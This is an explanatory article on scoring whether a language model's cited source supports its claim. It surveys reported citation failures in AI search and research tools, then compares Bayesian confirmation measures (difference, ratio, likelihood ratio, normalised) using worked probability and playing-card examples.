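# Measuring whether a model's cited evidence supports its stated conclusion

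## What it means for a source to support a claim

Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, often cite sources for the statements they write. Readers who rely on such a statement want to know how well the source supports it, and people who evaluate these systems need to quantify that support. For about a century, philosophers of science have studied the general question of how far a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, under the name of confirmation theory. They write h for the hypothesis and e for the evidence. In a cited answer, h is the claim that needs support and e is the cited passage. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, e can instead be a step of that reasoning.

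A working link to a page on the right topic can still fail to support a claim. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times story in the Miami Herald, gives an example. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview (the machine-written summary above the search results) answered 1987 and linked to three pages. The first was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photos of a visit to the museum in Kingston, but it had nothing about when the museum opened. The second, a travel blog, was vague about the date, and the third, a Wikipedia article, gave both 1986 and 1987 as the founding year. The museum opened on 11 May 1986.

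In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models search the web and write reports with links. They then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links opened and more than 80 percent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations passed the factual check. A language model did the factual check, and the team calibrated it by hand on only 50 to 100 judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

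Human raters have found the same fault. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions and found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent, counting answers that gave no sources. Google's Gemini had such problems in 72 percent of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25 percent. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that create an impression of research but support nothing.

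An answer can also be right while its sources fail to support it. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that the AI company Oumi checked 1,609 AI Overviews and found the correct answer in about 91 percent. In 39 percent, the answer was correct and every claim had a supporting source, while 52 percent were correct but included at least one claim that the linked text did not support. Oumi's software looked only at the fragment of the page that Google's link pointed to, so support elsewhere on the page did not count. Readers cannot tell a correct but unsupported claim from a false one by following the link. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* makes this point about Wikipedia articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. More than two thirds of them contained a plausible sentence that cited a real, relevant-looking source, but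 the source did not contain the information.

### How a model comes to cite

A language model generates text by predicting what comes next, using its prompt and the parameters it learned in training. This process doesn't identify sources, so developers have to add a way to cite them. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two methods. In generation-time citation, the model writes the answer and its citations together. Usually, software has already searched the web or a document collection and added relevant passages to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In post-hoc citation, the model drafts its answer first, and software then searches for pages that match the draft.

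In research, models usually search for sources before they write. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found 126 approaches that bring in outside text. Of these, 58 percent search before writing, 18 percent add sources afterwards, 20 percent use text the user supplies, and 4 percent search while writing.

The order in which a system finds sources and writes sentences limits what a citation can show. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that a citation that software adds after the model writes a sentence cannot have shaped that sentence. If the passages were already in the prompt, the model may have drawn the sentence from them, or it may have produced the answer from its training and picked a passage to match.

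Deep research systems, which search many times and then write a long report, put more steps between a source and the sentence that cites it. One agent (a model with its own task) condenses pages, another turns the results into notes, and a third assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the note-writing agent got the content or the citations wrong in 71 percent of sampled sentences. Snippets copied from single documents had a 4 percent error rate.

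Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Citing earlier work, Wallat and colleagues note that models rely heavily on these steps in some tasks but merely produce them after the fact in others, so the steps are not always the grounds for the answer.

### Prior and posterior

Most work on evidential support now uses probability, and a common reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The prior, P(h), is the probability of the claim before anyone takes the evidence into account. The posterior, P(h|e), is its probability given the evidence. Bayes' rule connects them:

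P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(e|h) is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true. P(e) is the probability of seeing the evidence at all, which equals P(e|h) × P(h) + P(e|¬h) × P(¬h), where ¬h means the claim is false.

Suppose h is the claim that a patient has a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The evidence e is a positive result on a test that catches every case but gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. Then P(h) is 0.001, P(e|h) is 1, and P(e) is 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999, or about 0.051. The posterior P(h|e) is 0.001 / 0.051, or roughly 0.02. Equivalently, out of 100,000 people, all 100 with the disease test positive, and so do 4,995 healthy people, so only about one in fifty people who test positive has the disease.

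All of these numbers depend on background knowledge, which philosophers write as k and often leave out of the formula. If the patient had come in with symptoms, the prior would have been higher, and so would the posterior. The same is true of cited claims. Someone who grew up in Kingston and someone who has never heard of the museum start with different priors for "it opened in 1986", and the same newspaper page changes their confidence by different amounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013), philosophers disagree about which degrees of belief are acceptable. Some accept any that obey the laws of probability, while others add constraints, in the extreme case enough to allow only one set of probabilities.

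Evaluators also have to keep e out of k. If the background already includes the passage, P(e) is 1, the posterior equals the prior, and the passage appears to support nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Their standard example is general relativity, which drew support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. The problem arises in a new form with language models, because their training data may well include the page they cite.

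### Firmness and increase in firmness

"The evidence supports the claim" can mean that the claim is probably true given the evidence, or that the evidence has made the claim more probable than it was. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap separated the two meanings in the 1962 edition of his *Logical Foundations of Probability*, and Fitelson quotes his definitions in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*. Carnap called the first meaning confirmation as firmness, and spent almost the whole book on it. He defined it as "How probable the hypothesis H is on the basis of the evidence E", which is the posterior probability. The second meaning, confirmation as increase in firmness, is the amount by which the evidence raises that probability, also called incremental support.

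A positive result on the medical test makes the disease about twenty times as probable as before, but the claim that the patient has it still has very little firmness, because the patient is almost certainly healthy. The probability that the patient is healthy drops from 0.999 to 0.98, so that claim remains very firm even though the test counted against it. Firmness can also be high when the evidence changes nothing. A reader who gives 0.95 to the claim that the Bob Marley Museum opened in the 1980s will still give it 0.95 after looking at Cedella Marley's photos.

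The statistician I. J. Good wrote that if the posterior is close to 1 but below the prior, "you ought not to say that h was confirmed by e". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. A child reports abuse, and a forensic psychiatrist takes the report to confirm that the father is guilty. Had the child denied it, the psychiatrist would have taken the denial to confirm guilt too, on the theory that violence had prompted it. The report and the denial can both confirm guilt in the sense of firmness, because guilt can be more likely than not either way, but they cannot both support it incrementally. The prior is a weighted average of the posteriors given e and given not-e, so if one is above the prior, the other must be below it.

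Another advantage of firmness is that it passes from a claim to its consequences, because whatever follows logically from a claim is at least as probable as the claim itself. Incremental support does not always pass on in this way. Learning that a card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26, but leaves the probability that it is an ace at 1/13, even though being an ace follows from being the ace of spades. For someone who has to act on a claim, how probable it is also usually matters more than how much one page raised that probability.

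### Posterior, support and reliance

Evaluators of a cited claim can ask how probable the claim is given the source, and separately how much the source raises that probability. Neither answer depends on which model wrote the claim or why. A third, causal question is whether the model relied on the source when it wrote the claim. Wallat and colleagues discuss this under the name of citation faithfulness, though their definition also requires the source to support the claim. A model can rely on a source that does not support its claim, for example by misreading a passage and citing it for something it does not establish.

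Suppose a model has the positive test result in its prompt, writes "the patient has the disease", and cites the result. The model relied on the source, because it would not have written the sentence without it. The source also strongly supports the claim. Even so, the claim is still about 98 percent likely to be false.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that contains that very sentence. The page adds almost nothing to the confidence of a reader who was already 99 percent sure, though it would add a great deal for a reader torn between Berlin and Bonn. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have recalled it from training and then found a page that agreed. The text and the citation are identical in both cases, so reading them can't show whether the model relied on the page.

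### Entailment

Logical entailment is the limiting case of support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004), premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every logically possible state of affairs that makes the premises true. Fitelson uses playing cards to illustrate how entailment differs from weaker support. "The card is the ace of spades" entails "the card is a spade", and makes its probability 1 whatever the prior was. "The card is a ten or a jack" supports "the card is a face card" without entailing it, raising its probability from 12/52, or about 0.23, to one half.

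Language researchers use "entail" more loosely, to mean that a passage, if taken as true, establishes a statement. To judge this, they use either a classifier trained for the purpose, called a natural language inference (NLI) model, or a general language model with suitable instructions. The output is an entailment score. Some looseness is unavoidable because, by the strict definition, contradictory premises entail everything, since no possible state of affairs makes them all true. The Wikipedia article with two founding dates would entail any founding date.

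Another case in the Miami Herald story shows a larger difficulty with the words "taken as true". The podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with Germain as the winner. A day later Google was listing Germain first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and citing the victory. The post does entail that Germain won, but a reader who follows the link learns only that somebody has posted this, and given that fact alone the claim is not at all probable. An entailment score treats the content of the passage as the evidence, whereas a cautious reader has to base the claim's posterior probability on the fact that the passage exists and on what they know about who wrote it.

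### AUROC

To test a score, researchers collect pairs of claims and sources, have people label each pair as supported or unsupported, and measure how well the score separates the two groups. A common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of supported pairs that score above it against the share of unsupported pairs that do. The area equals the chance that a random supported pair scores higher than a random unsupported one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

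Suppose three supported pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsupported pairs score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to compare a supported pair with an unsupported one. The supported pair scores higher in every comparison except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. A high AUROC therefore does not show that a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of support, or where an evaluator should set the cut-off for rejecting a citation. Its interpretation also depends on what the annotators labelled. If they marked whether the page backs the sentence, a score with an AUROC of 0.95 predicts that well, but it could still do no better than chance at identifying the citations that the model relied on.

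## The difference, ratio and likelihood measures

Incremental support is the amount by which a source changes the probability of a claim, and people can reasonably disagree about how to measure a change. *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (Crupi, Festa and Buttasi, 2010) illustrates this with a dispute from seventeenth-century Florence. A horse was worth a hundred crowns, but one person had estimated its price at ten crowns and another at a thousand. The priest Tolomeo Nozzolini considered the higher estimate worse, because it was 900 crowns too high and the other was only 90 too low. Galileo thought the estimates were equally bad, since each was wrong by a factor of ten.

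Applied to probabilities, Nozzolini's method gives the difference measure of support and Galileo's gives the ratio measure.

### Differences and ratios

The difference measure is the posterior minus the prior:

D = P(h|e) − P(h)

If a page raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 50 to 90 percent, the difference measure D is 0.4. A negative value means the page counts against the claim, and 0 means it makes no difference. *Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation* (Festa and Cevolani, 2017) credits this measure to Carnap, who also distinguished firmness from increase in firmness.

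The ratio measure is the posterior divided by the prior:

R = P(h|e) / P(h)

The same page now gets 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, because the claim has become 1.8 times as probable. A value of 1 is neutral, and anything lower counts against the claim. Festa and Cevolani trace R to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who introduced it in 1921. Some statisticians call it the relative belief ratio. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) argues that it would make Bayesian statistics much simpler, though few people use it for that.

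These measures can give very different results for improbable claims. Crupi and colleagues report an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which one claim's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. R is 9 for the first claim and 10 for the second, which Sober found absurd. Roberto Festa answered with an example in which one claim's probability rises from one in a million to 0.1 and another's rises from 0.7 to 0.8. D is about 0.1 for both, but R is 100,000 for the first and 1.14 for the second. Festa thought R was the better measure in this case.

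### The likelihood ratio and the weight of evidence

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

LR = P(e|h) / P(e|¬h)

For a positive result on the medical test in the previous section, these probabilities are 1 and 0.05, so LR is 20. For a cited page, LR is how many times more likely such a page would be to exist and turn up in the search if the claim were true than if it were false. The neutral value is again 1.

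This formula doesn't mention the prior or the posterior, but it has a simple connection to both. Bayes' rule applies to the claim and to its negation:

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(¬h|e) = P(e|¬h) × P(¬h) / P(e)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(e):

P(h|e) / P(¬h|e) = LR × P(h) / P(¬h)

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.9 means odds of 9, or "9 to 1". The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR). In the medical example, the prior odds are 1 to 999. A positive test multiplies them by 20, giving odds of 20 to 999, or a probability of about 0.02.

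Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR

I. J. Good called log LR the weight of evidence. *Weight of Evidence* gives the relation as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Good learned this approach as Alan Turing's main statistical assistant. According to *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979), Turing called LR the "factor in favour of a hypothesis" and named a unit for its logarithm, the ban. A ban is the weight of evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban.

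Good thought one deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 1.26, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that a person can notice. Doubling the odds takes 3 decibans, and multiplying them by 20 takes 13. The formula predates Turing's work; Good found it in a 1921 paper by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys. Philosophers associate LR with Good because he argued for it in a 1950 book.

Log-odds also spread out the ends of the probability scale. The probabilities 0.99 and 0.9999 look almost the same, but their odds are 99 and 9,999, or 20 and 40 decibans. Arbital's online guide *Bayes' rule* describes the log-odds scale as a bar that extends indefinitely in both directions. Evidence with an LR of 2 moves a belief the same distance along this bar wherever the belief starts.

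LR can take any value from 0 to infinity, which is awkward for a score. The philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, in *Degree of Factual Support* (1952), proposed a measure that runs from −1 to 1:

(P(e|h) − P(e|¬h)) / (P(e|h) + P(e|¬h))

Dividing the top and bottom by P(e|¬h) shows that the measure equals (LR − 1) / (LR + 1). An LR of 9 gives 0.8, and an LR of 1/9 gives −0.8. The measure reaches 1 only if the evidence would be impossible if the claim were false.

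### Why log R is pointwise mutual information

The logarithm of R is also a standard quantity in information theory, called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. By definition, P(h|e) is P(h and e) / P(e), and putting this into log R gives the usual formula for PMI:

log R = log [P(h and e) / (P(h) × P(e))]

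Swapping h and e doesn't change the right-hand side, so if a source makes a claim 20 times as probable, the truth of the claim would also make the source 20 times as probable.

Playing cards show how strange this symmetry can be for a measure of support. Learning that a card is black doubles the probability that it is a spade, from 1/4 to 1/2, and learning that it is a spade doubles the probability that it is black, from 1/2 to 1. R is 2 in both directions, although a spade must be black and a black card has only an even chance of being a spade. D and LR distinguish the two cases. From black to spade, D is 0.25 and LR is 3, while from spade to black, D is 0.5 and LR is infinite.

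All of these measures are symmetric in a weaker sense, because e raises the probability of h exactly when h raises the probability of e. *On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) gives seven proofs of this. Christensen (1999) found this symmetry hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of evidence, because people say that evidence supports a hypothesis but don't usually add that the hypothesis is also some evidence for the evidence. With R, unlike the other measures, the amount of support is also the same in both directions.

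Good also gives an equation that connects log R to the weight of evidence:

log LR = log R for h − log R for ¬h

Log R depends only on the change in the probability that the claim is true, while log LR also depends on the change in the probability that it is false. This matters most for claims that were already likely. If a source raises a claim's probability from 0.98 to 0.999, that probability rises by only about 2%, but the probability that the claim is false falls to a twentieth of what it was.

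### The normalised measure

Probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0, so a source has only limited room to change them. The normalised measure, Z, is the share of that room that the source uses. For a source that raises the probability of the claim,

Z = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / P(¬h)

and for a source that lowers it,

Z = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / P(h)

If a claim's probability starts at 0.5, it can rise by at most 0.5. A rise to 0.9 is 80 percent of that maximum, so Z is 0.8. Z is 1 when the source proves the claim and −1 when the source refutes it.

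*On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) derives this formula from seven existing measures whose scores for conclusive evidence vary, whether for proofs, refutations or both. It divides each measure by the score that measure would give if the evidence were conclusive. For a source that proves the claim, D equals P(¬h), so dividing D by P(¬h) gives Z. The paper's version of the ratio measure, R − 1, equals P(¬h) / P(h) for such a source, and dividing R − 1 by that value gives Z too. Dividing the other five measures in the same way also gives Z. The formula had already appeared in a 1958 paper by Nicholas Rescher and in a 1975 model of medical reasoning by Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan.

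Christensen's own measure, S, uses a different comparison. In place of the prior, it subtracts the probability that the claim would have if the evidence were false:

S = P(h|e) − P(h|¬e)

The prior is an average of P(h|e) and P(h|¬e), weighted by P(e) and P(¬e), so S = D / P(¬e). S therefore depends on how probable the evidence was, as well as on the prior and the posterior. Suppose a guidebook entry raises a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. S is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 if the reader had given such an entry a probability of 0.5, but about 0.40 if the reader had given it 0.01. Christensen was partly concerned with the problem of old evidence, where D is close to 0.

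### Five claims and their sources

The following table applies D, R, LR and Z to five claims that a language model might write. The probabilities are invented and represent one imaginary reader's beliefs before and after looking at the cited page.

| Pair | Claim | Cited source | Prior | Posterior | Difference (D) | Ratio (R) | LR | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canberra is the capital of Australia | A hotel's website that calls Canberra the capital | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 1.019 | 20.4 | 0.95 |
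| B | The mayor resigned this morning | An anonymous social media post | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 20 | 20.4 | 0.019 |
| C | The museum closes on Mondays | A recent guidebook | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.8 |
| D | Aspirin can irritate the stomach | An article about who invented aspirin | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | The ferry runs every day | A forum post complaining that there was no ferry on Sunday | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.19 | −0.04 |

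Ranking the pairs from best to worst supported gives a different order in every case:

| Ranked by | Order |
|---|---|
| Posterior | A, then D and E tied, then C, B |
| Difference | C, then A and B tied, then D, E |
| Ratio | B, C, A, D, E |
| Likelihood ratio | A and B tied, then C, D, E |
| Normalised measure | A, C, B, D, E |

The aspirin and ferry claims have higher posteriors than the museum claim, though the aspirin article is irrelevant and the forum post counts against the ferry claim it is cited for. Both claims rank high because the reader already believed them.

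The difference measure gives its highest scores to claims near the middle of the scale, because they have the most room to move in either direction. The claim that Canberra is the capital has a prior of 0.98, so even a copy of the law that made it the capital could score at most 0.02. The mayor's resignation has plenty of room to become more probable, but multiplying its probability of 0.001 by 20 adds only 0.019. The hotel's website and the anonymous post therefore get about the same low score.

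The ratio measure R cannot exceed 1 / P(h). That limit is 1.02 for the Canberra claim and 1,000 for the mayor's resignation, so R favours improbable claims and gives almost the same score to every source for a claim whose probability is already near 1. The anonymous post scores highest on this measure, even though it leaves the resignation claim 98 percent likely to be false.

Near 0, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so LR is close to R, and both are about 20 for the anonymous post. Near 1, odds and probabilities differ widely, because odds can grow without limit. The hotel's website raises the reader's odds for Canberra from 49 to 999, a factor of 20.4. The anonymous post has exactly the same LR, because the probability that the mayor has resigned rises from 0.001 to 0.02, while the probability that Canberra is not the capital falls from 0.02 to 0.001. In decibans, the Canberra claim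 goes from 16.9 to 30.0 and the resignation from −30.0 to −16.9, a gain of 13.1 for each.

Two more invented cases show how a final probability near 1 affects LR. One claim rises from 0.001 to 0.05 and another from 0.019 to 0.95, so R is 50 for both. LR is about 53 for the first claim and 981 for the second, because odds are much larger than probability when the probability is close to 1. D also differs, at 0.049 for the first and 0.931 for the second.

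When the prior is near 0, Z behaves like the difference measure because the distance to certainty is nearly 1. The anonymous post covers only 1.9 percent of that distance. When the prior is near 1, the distance is short, so a small rise can cover most of it. The hotel's website, for example, removes 95 percent of the reader's remaining doubt. For a fall, Z divides the change by the prior instead, so if another page lowered the probability of the Canberra claim from 0.999 back to 0.98, Z would be only −0.019.

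For example, D, R and Z make the forum post look almost harmless to the ferry claim, with scores of −0.04, 0.96 and −0.04. But the LR of 0.19 is a weight of −7.2 decibans, not much smaller in size than the 9.5 decibans the guidebook provides for the museum claim. The post lowers the odds that the ferry runs every day from 99 to 19, and raises the chance that it doesn't from 1 percent to 5 percent.

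The four measures give different amounts of support, but on all of them the aspirin article is neutral and the forum post counts against its claim. Molnar explains that this must happen because, once P(h) and P(e) are fixed, only the probability that h and e are both true can vary. The evidence is neutral when that probability equals P(h) × P(e), and every measure changes sign there (or passes 1, for R and LR). An evaluator who only wants to know whether a source supports a claim at all could use any of them.

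### Ordinal equivalence

Two measures are ordinally equivalent if they rank all pairs of claim and evidence by support in the same order, with the same ties. LR, log LR and Kemeny and Oppenheim's (LR − 1) / (LR + 1) are ordinally equivalent because each increases whenever the others do. R, log R and R − 1 form another such group.

A score's range therefore doesn't reliably show what the score measures. Crupi and colleagues list a version of the ratio measure R, P(h|e) / (P(h|e) + P(h)), that lies between 0 and 1 and has a neutral value of one half. It ranks claims exactly as R does, though it could easily be mistaken for a probability.

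Ordinally equivalent measures have the same AUROC on any set of labelled citations, since AUROC depends only on order, but their averages can rank systems differently. Suppose system A gives two citations with LRs of 100 and 1, and system B gives two with LRs of 16 each. A has the higher average LR (50.5 against 16), but B has the higher average weight of evidence (12 decibans against 10). An evaluator who reports averages therefore has to choose a specific formula as well as a family of equivalent ones.

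Most of the measures that philosophers have proposed are not ordinally equivalent to one another. Crupi and colleagues showed this with four arguments, each made up of a piece of evidence and a hypothesis:

| Argument | Probability of the evidence | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

They then applied eight measures from the literature and got eight different rankings. From strongest support to weakest, these are:

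- Carnap's difference measure, P(h|e) − P(h): 2, 1, 4, 3
- Christensen's S, P(h|e) − P(h|¬e): 3, 4, 2, 1
- Mortimer's P(e|h) − P(e): 1, 3, 4, 2
- Nozick's P(e|h) − P(e|¬h): 4, 3, 1, 2
- Carnap's other measure, P(e and h) − P(e) × P(h): 3, 4, 1, 2
- Finch's version of the ratio measure, P(h|e) / P(h) − 1: 1, 2, 3, 4
- Rips's 1 − P(¬h|e) / P(¬h): 4, 3, 2, 1
- Kemeny and Oppenheim's (LR − 1) / (LR + 1): 1, 4, 2, 3

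Every argument comes first on at least one measure and last on at least one other. Finch's and Rips's measures rank the arguments in exactly opposite orders, because Finch's is the proportional rise in the probability of the hypothesis and Rips's is the proportional fall in the probability that it is false. Argument 1 makes its hypothesis 16 times as probable but reduces the probability that it is false by only 31 percent. Argument 4 makes its hypothesis only 1.4 times as probable but reduces the probability that it is false by 93 percent. LR depends on both changes and gives the two arguments similar scores, 23 and 21.

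Z would rank the four arguments in the same order as Rips's measure, because the two formulas differ only when the evidence counts against the hypothesis. Z can't go below −1, but Rips's measure can go much lower if the hypothesis was very probable to begin with. If a source refuted the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which has a prior of 0.98, Z would be −1 and Rips's measure would be −49.

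## Tests that separate good measures of support from bad ones

To choose between these measures, philosophers usually propose a condition that any good measure should meet, illustrate it with an example, and check which measures fail it. Many of the examples use playing cards, because everyone agrees on the probabilities. A citation score that fails one of these conditions will rank some cited claims in an order few readers would accept.

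Almost everyone agrees that when two sources bear on the same claim, the one that leaves the claim more probable should get the higher score. D, R, LR and Z all meet this condition, because each rises with the posterior when the prior stays the same. *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation* (Glass and McCartney, 2015) notes that the condition rules out Christensen's S and Nozick's measure. For example, the unexpected guidebook entry in the previous section raised a claim from 0.5 to 0.9 and had an S of about 0.40, whereas a page that raised the same claim only to 0.8 would have an S of 0.6 if the reader had given that page a prior probability of 0.5.

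An evaluator who only wants the best source for one sentence can therefore use D, R, LR or Z and pick the same source. The four measures can produce different rankings when the evaluator compares support for different claims, which is necessary for scoring a whole answer.

### Proof should score highest

If a source proves a claim, no other source could support the claim better, so a measure should give proof the maximum score and refutation the minimum. The philosopher Branden Fitelson named this condition logicality. Crupi and colleagues use a close variant that requires every conclusive source to score above every inconclusive one, even when the claims differ. Of the eight measures they collected from the literature, only Kemeny and Oppenheim's version of LR passes, though Z, which is not one of the eight, also does.

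Their proof includes an example with a fair die. A report that the die landed on 2 proves that it did not land on 1, a claim whose prior was already 5/6. A report that it landed on 1 or 2 only raises the probability that it landed on 1 from 1/6 to 1/2. But D and R are higher for the second report (0.33 and 3) than for the first (0.17 and 1.2). LR and Z are higher for the first report (infinite and 1) than for the second (5 and 0.4).

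A citation score based on D or R would make the same mistake with well-known facts, because their probability can rise only a little. If an evaluator rejected every citation with a D below 0.1, no source could pass for a claim that readers already believed with more than 90 percent confidence.

Glass and McCartney accept that logicality makes sense if support is a generalisation of logical entailment, but they are less sure that it applies if support means how much evidence raises a claim's probability. Suppose one source raises the probability of a claim from 1 percent to 100 percent, and another raises a different claim from 99 percent to 100 percent. LR and Z give both sources the maximum score, even though the first raised the probability by 99 percentage points and the second by only one. Equal scores suit an evaluator who wants to know whether a page establishes a claim, but not one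 who wants to know how much readers learned from the page.

### Cautious claims and overstated ones

R gives the same score when the evidence and the claim are swapped, as it did with spades and black cards in the previous section. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, argue that a good measure should not do this. Crupi and colleagues make the same point with jacks and face cards (jacks, queens and kings). If a card is a jack, it is certain to be a face card, but a face card has only a one in three chance of being a jack.

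| Evidence | Claim | Prior | Posterior | D | R | LR | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card is a jack | It is a face card | 0.23 | 1 | 0.77 | 4.33 | infinite | 1 |
| The card is a face card | It is a jack | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 4.33 | 6 | 0.28 |

LR is infinite in the upper row because no non-face card is a jack. In the lower row, LR is 1 divided by 1/6, or 6, because every jack is a face card and so are 8 of the other 48 cards.

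If the evidence shows that a card is a jack, "it is a face card" is a cautious claim, but if the evidence shows only that it is a face card, "it is a jack" is an overstatement. Overstatement is common in cited answers. For example, a page might report that a festival takes place in the summer, and the answer might put it in July. R would give the same score if the page had July and the answer had summer.

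R does no better when the source stays the same and the claim becomes more specific. If the source reports that the card is a face card, R is 4.33 for "it is a face card", "it is a jack" and "it is the jack of hearts". Each claim entails the report, so P(e|h) is 1 and R is 1 / P(e). LR drops from infinity to 6 and then to 4.6, and Z drops from 1 to 0.28 and then to 0.07.

Eells and Fitelson reject R for this reason, along with Carnap's other measure, P(e and h) − P(e) × P(h). They also think evidence should support a claim exactly as much as it counts against the claim's negation, since there is "only so much credence to pass around", but they admit they have no decisive argument. The guidebook that raises the probability of "the museum closes on Mondays" from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability of its negation from 0.5 to 0.1. D is 0.4 for the claim and −0.4 for its negation, LR is 9 and 1/9,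 and Z is 0.8 and −0.8. R is 1.8 and 0.2, which is a rise by a factor of 1.8 but a fall by a factor of 5. With R, then, a source's apparent strength depends on whether the evaluator measures its support for a claim or its effect against the claim's negation.

The remaining question is whether the absence of a piece of evidence should count against a claim as much as its presence counts for it. Learning that a card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, while learning that it is some other card lowers the probability of black only from 1/2 to 25/51. D is 0.5 for the seven of spades and about −0.01 for its absence, but S is 0.51 and −0.51. If an evaluator used S for citations, the lack of a guidebook entry saying that a museum closes on Mondays would count against that claim as much as the entry would count for it, even if most guidebooks never mention closing days.

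D, LR and Z all pass these tests. Crupi and colleagues add a stricter one that only Z passes. In logic, if e refutes h then h refutes e, so they argue that evidence against a claim should have the same strength in both directions. In their example, two machines read cards with 95 percent accuracy. One reports that a card is an ace and the other that it is a face card, and the two reports are almost incompatible. Z is −0.47 whichever report serves as the evidence. LR is 0.46 with the ace report as evidence and 0.50 with the face-card report, a difference of less than half a deciban. Glass and McCartney reply that LR has the required symmetry when the refutation is complete, and that this may be enough. Evaluators of citations can probably ignore this test, because they always use the passage as the evidence and the claim as the hypothesis.

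### Claims padded with unsupported details

Suppose a model writes that a museum closes on Mondays and that its director is left-handed, and cites a guidebook that covers only the first claim. *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence* (Hawthorne and Fitelson, 2004) discusses the general form of this problem. On simple deductive theories of confirmation, evidence that confirms a claim h also confirms "h and x", for any claim x.

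R can't detect the padding. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by P(h) gives

R = P(h|e) / P(h) = P(e|h) / P(e)

For the padded claim, the numerator becomes P(e|h and x). The director's handedness has no effect on what a guidebook prints about Mondays, so P(e|h and x) equals P(e|h). P(e) does not involve the claim, so R stays the same.

Rewriting D and Z in terms of R shows why they fall. When the source supports the claim,

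D = (R − 1) × P(h)

Z = (R − 1) × P(h) / P(¬h)

Adding a detail to the claim lowers P(h) and raises P(¬h), so both measures drop. LR drops because its denominator, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, rises. The padded claim is also false if the museum closes on Mondays but the director is right-handed, and in that case the guidebook entry is just as likely as it was under the original claim.

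About one person in ten is left-handed, which gives these figures:

| Claim | Prior | Posterior | D | R | LR | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum closes on Mondays | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.8 |
| It closes on Mondays and its director is left-handed | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 1.88 | 0.04 |

The padded claim still gets positive support on every measure, so an evaluator who accepts any citation that raises the probability of its sentence would also accept the detail that the director is left-handed. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, gives a similar reason for doubting that a lower score solves the real problem. Fitelson answers that the guidebook still does not support the left-handedness itself, since incremental support for a claim need not extend to its consequences. When the detail is scored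 separately, its prior and posterior are both 0.1, so all four measures are neutral. This is a good reason to split an answer into small claims before scoring it.

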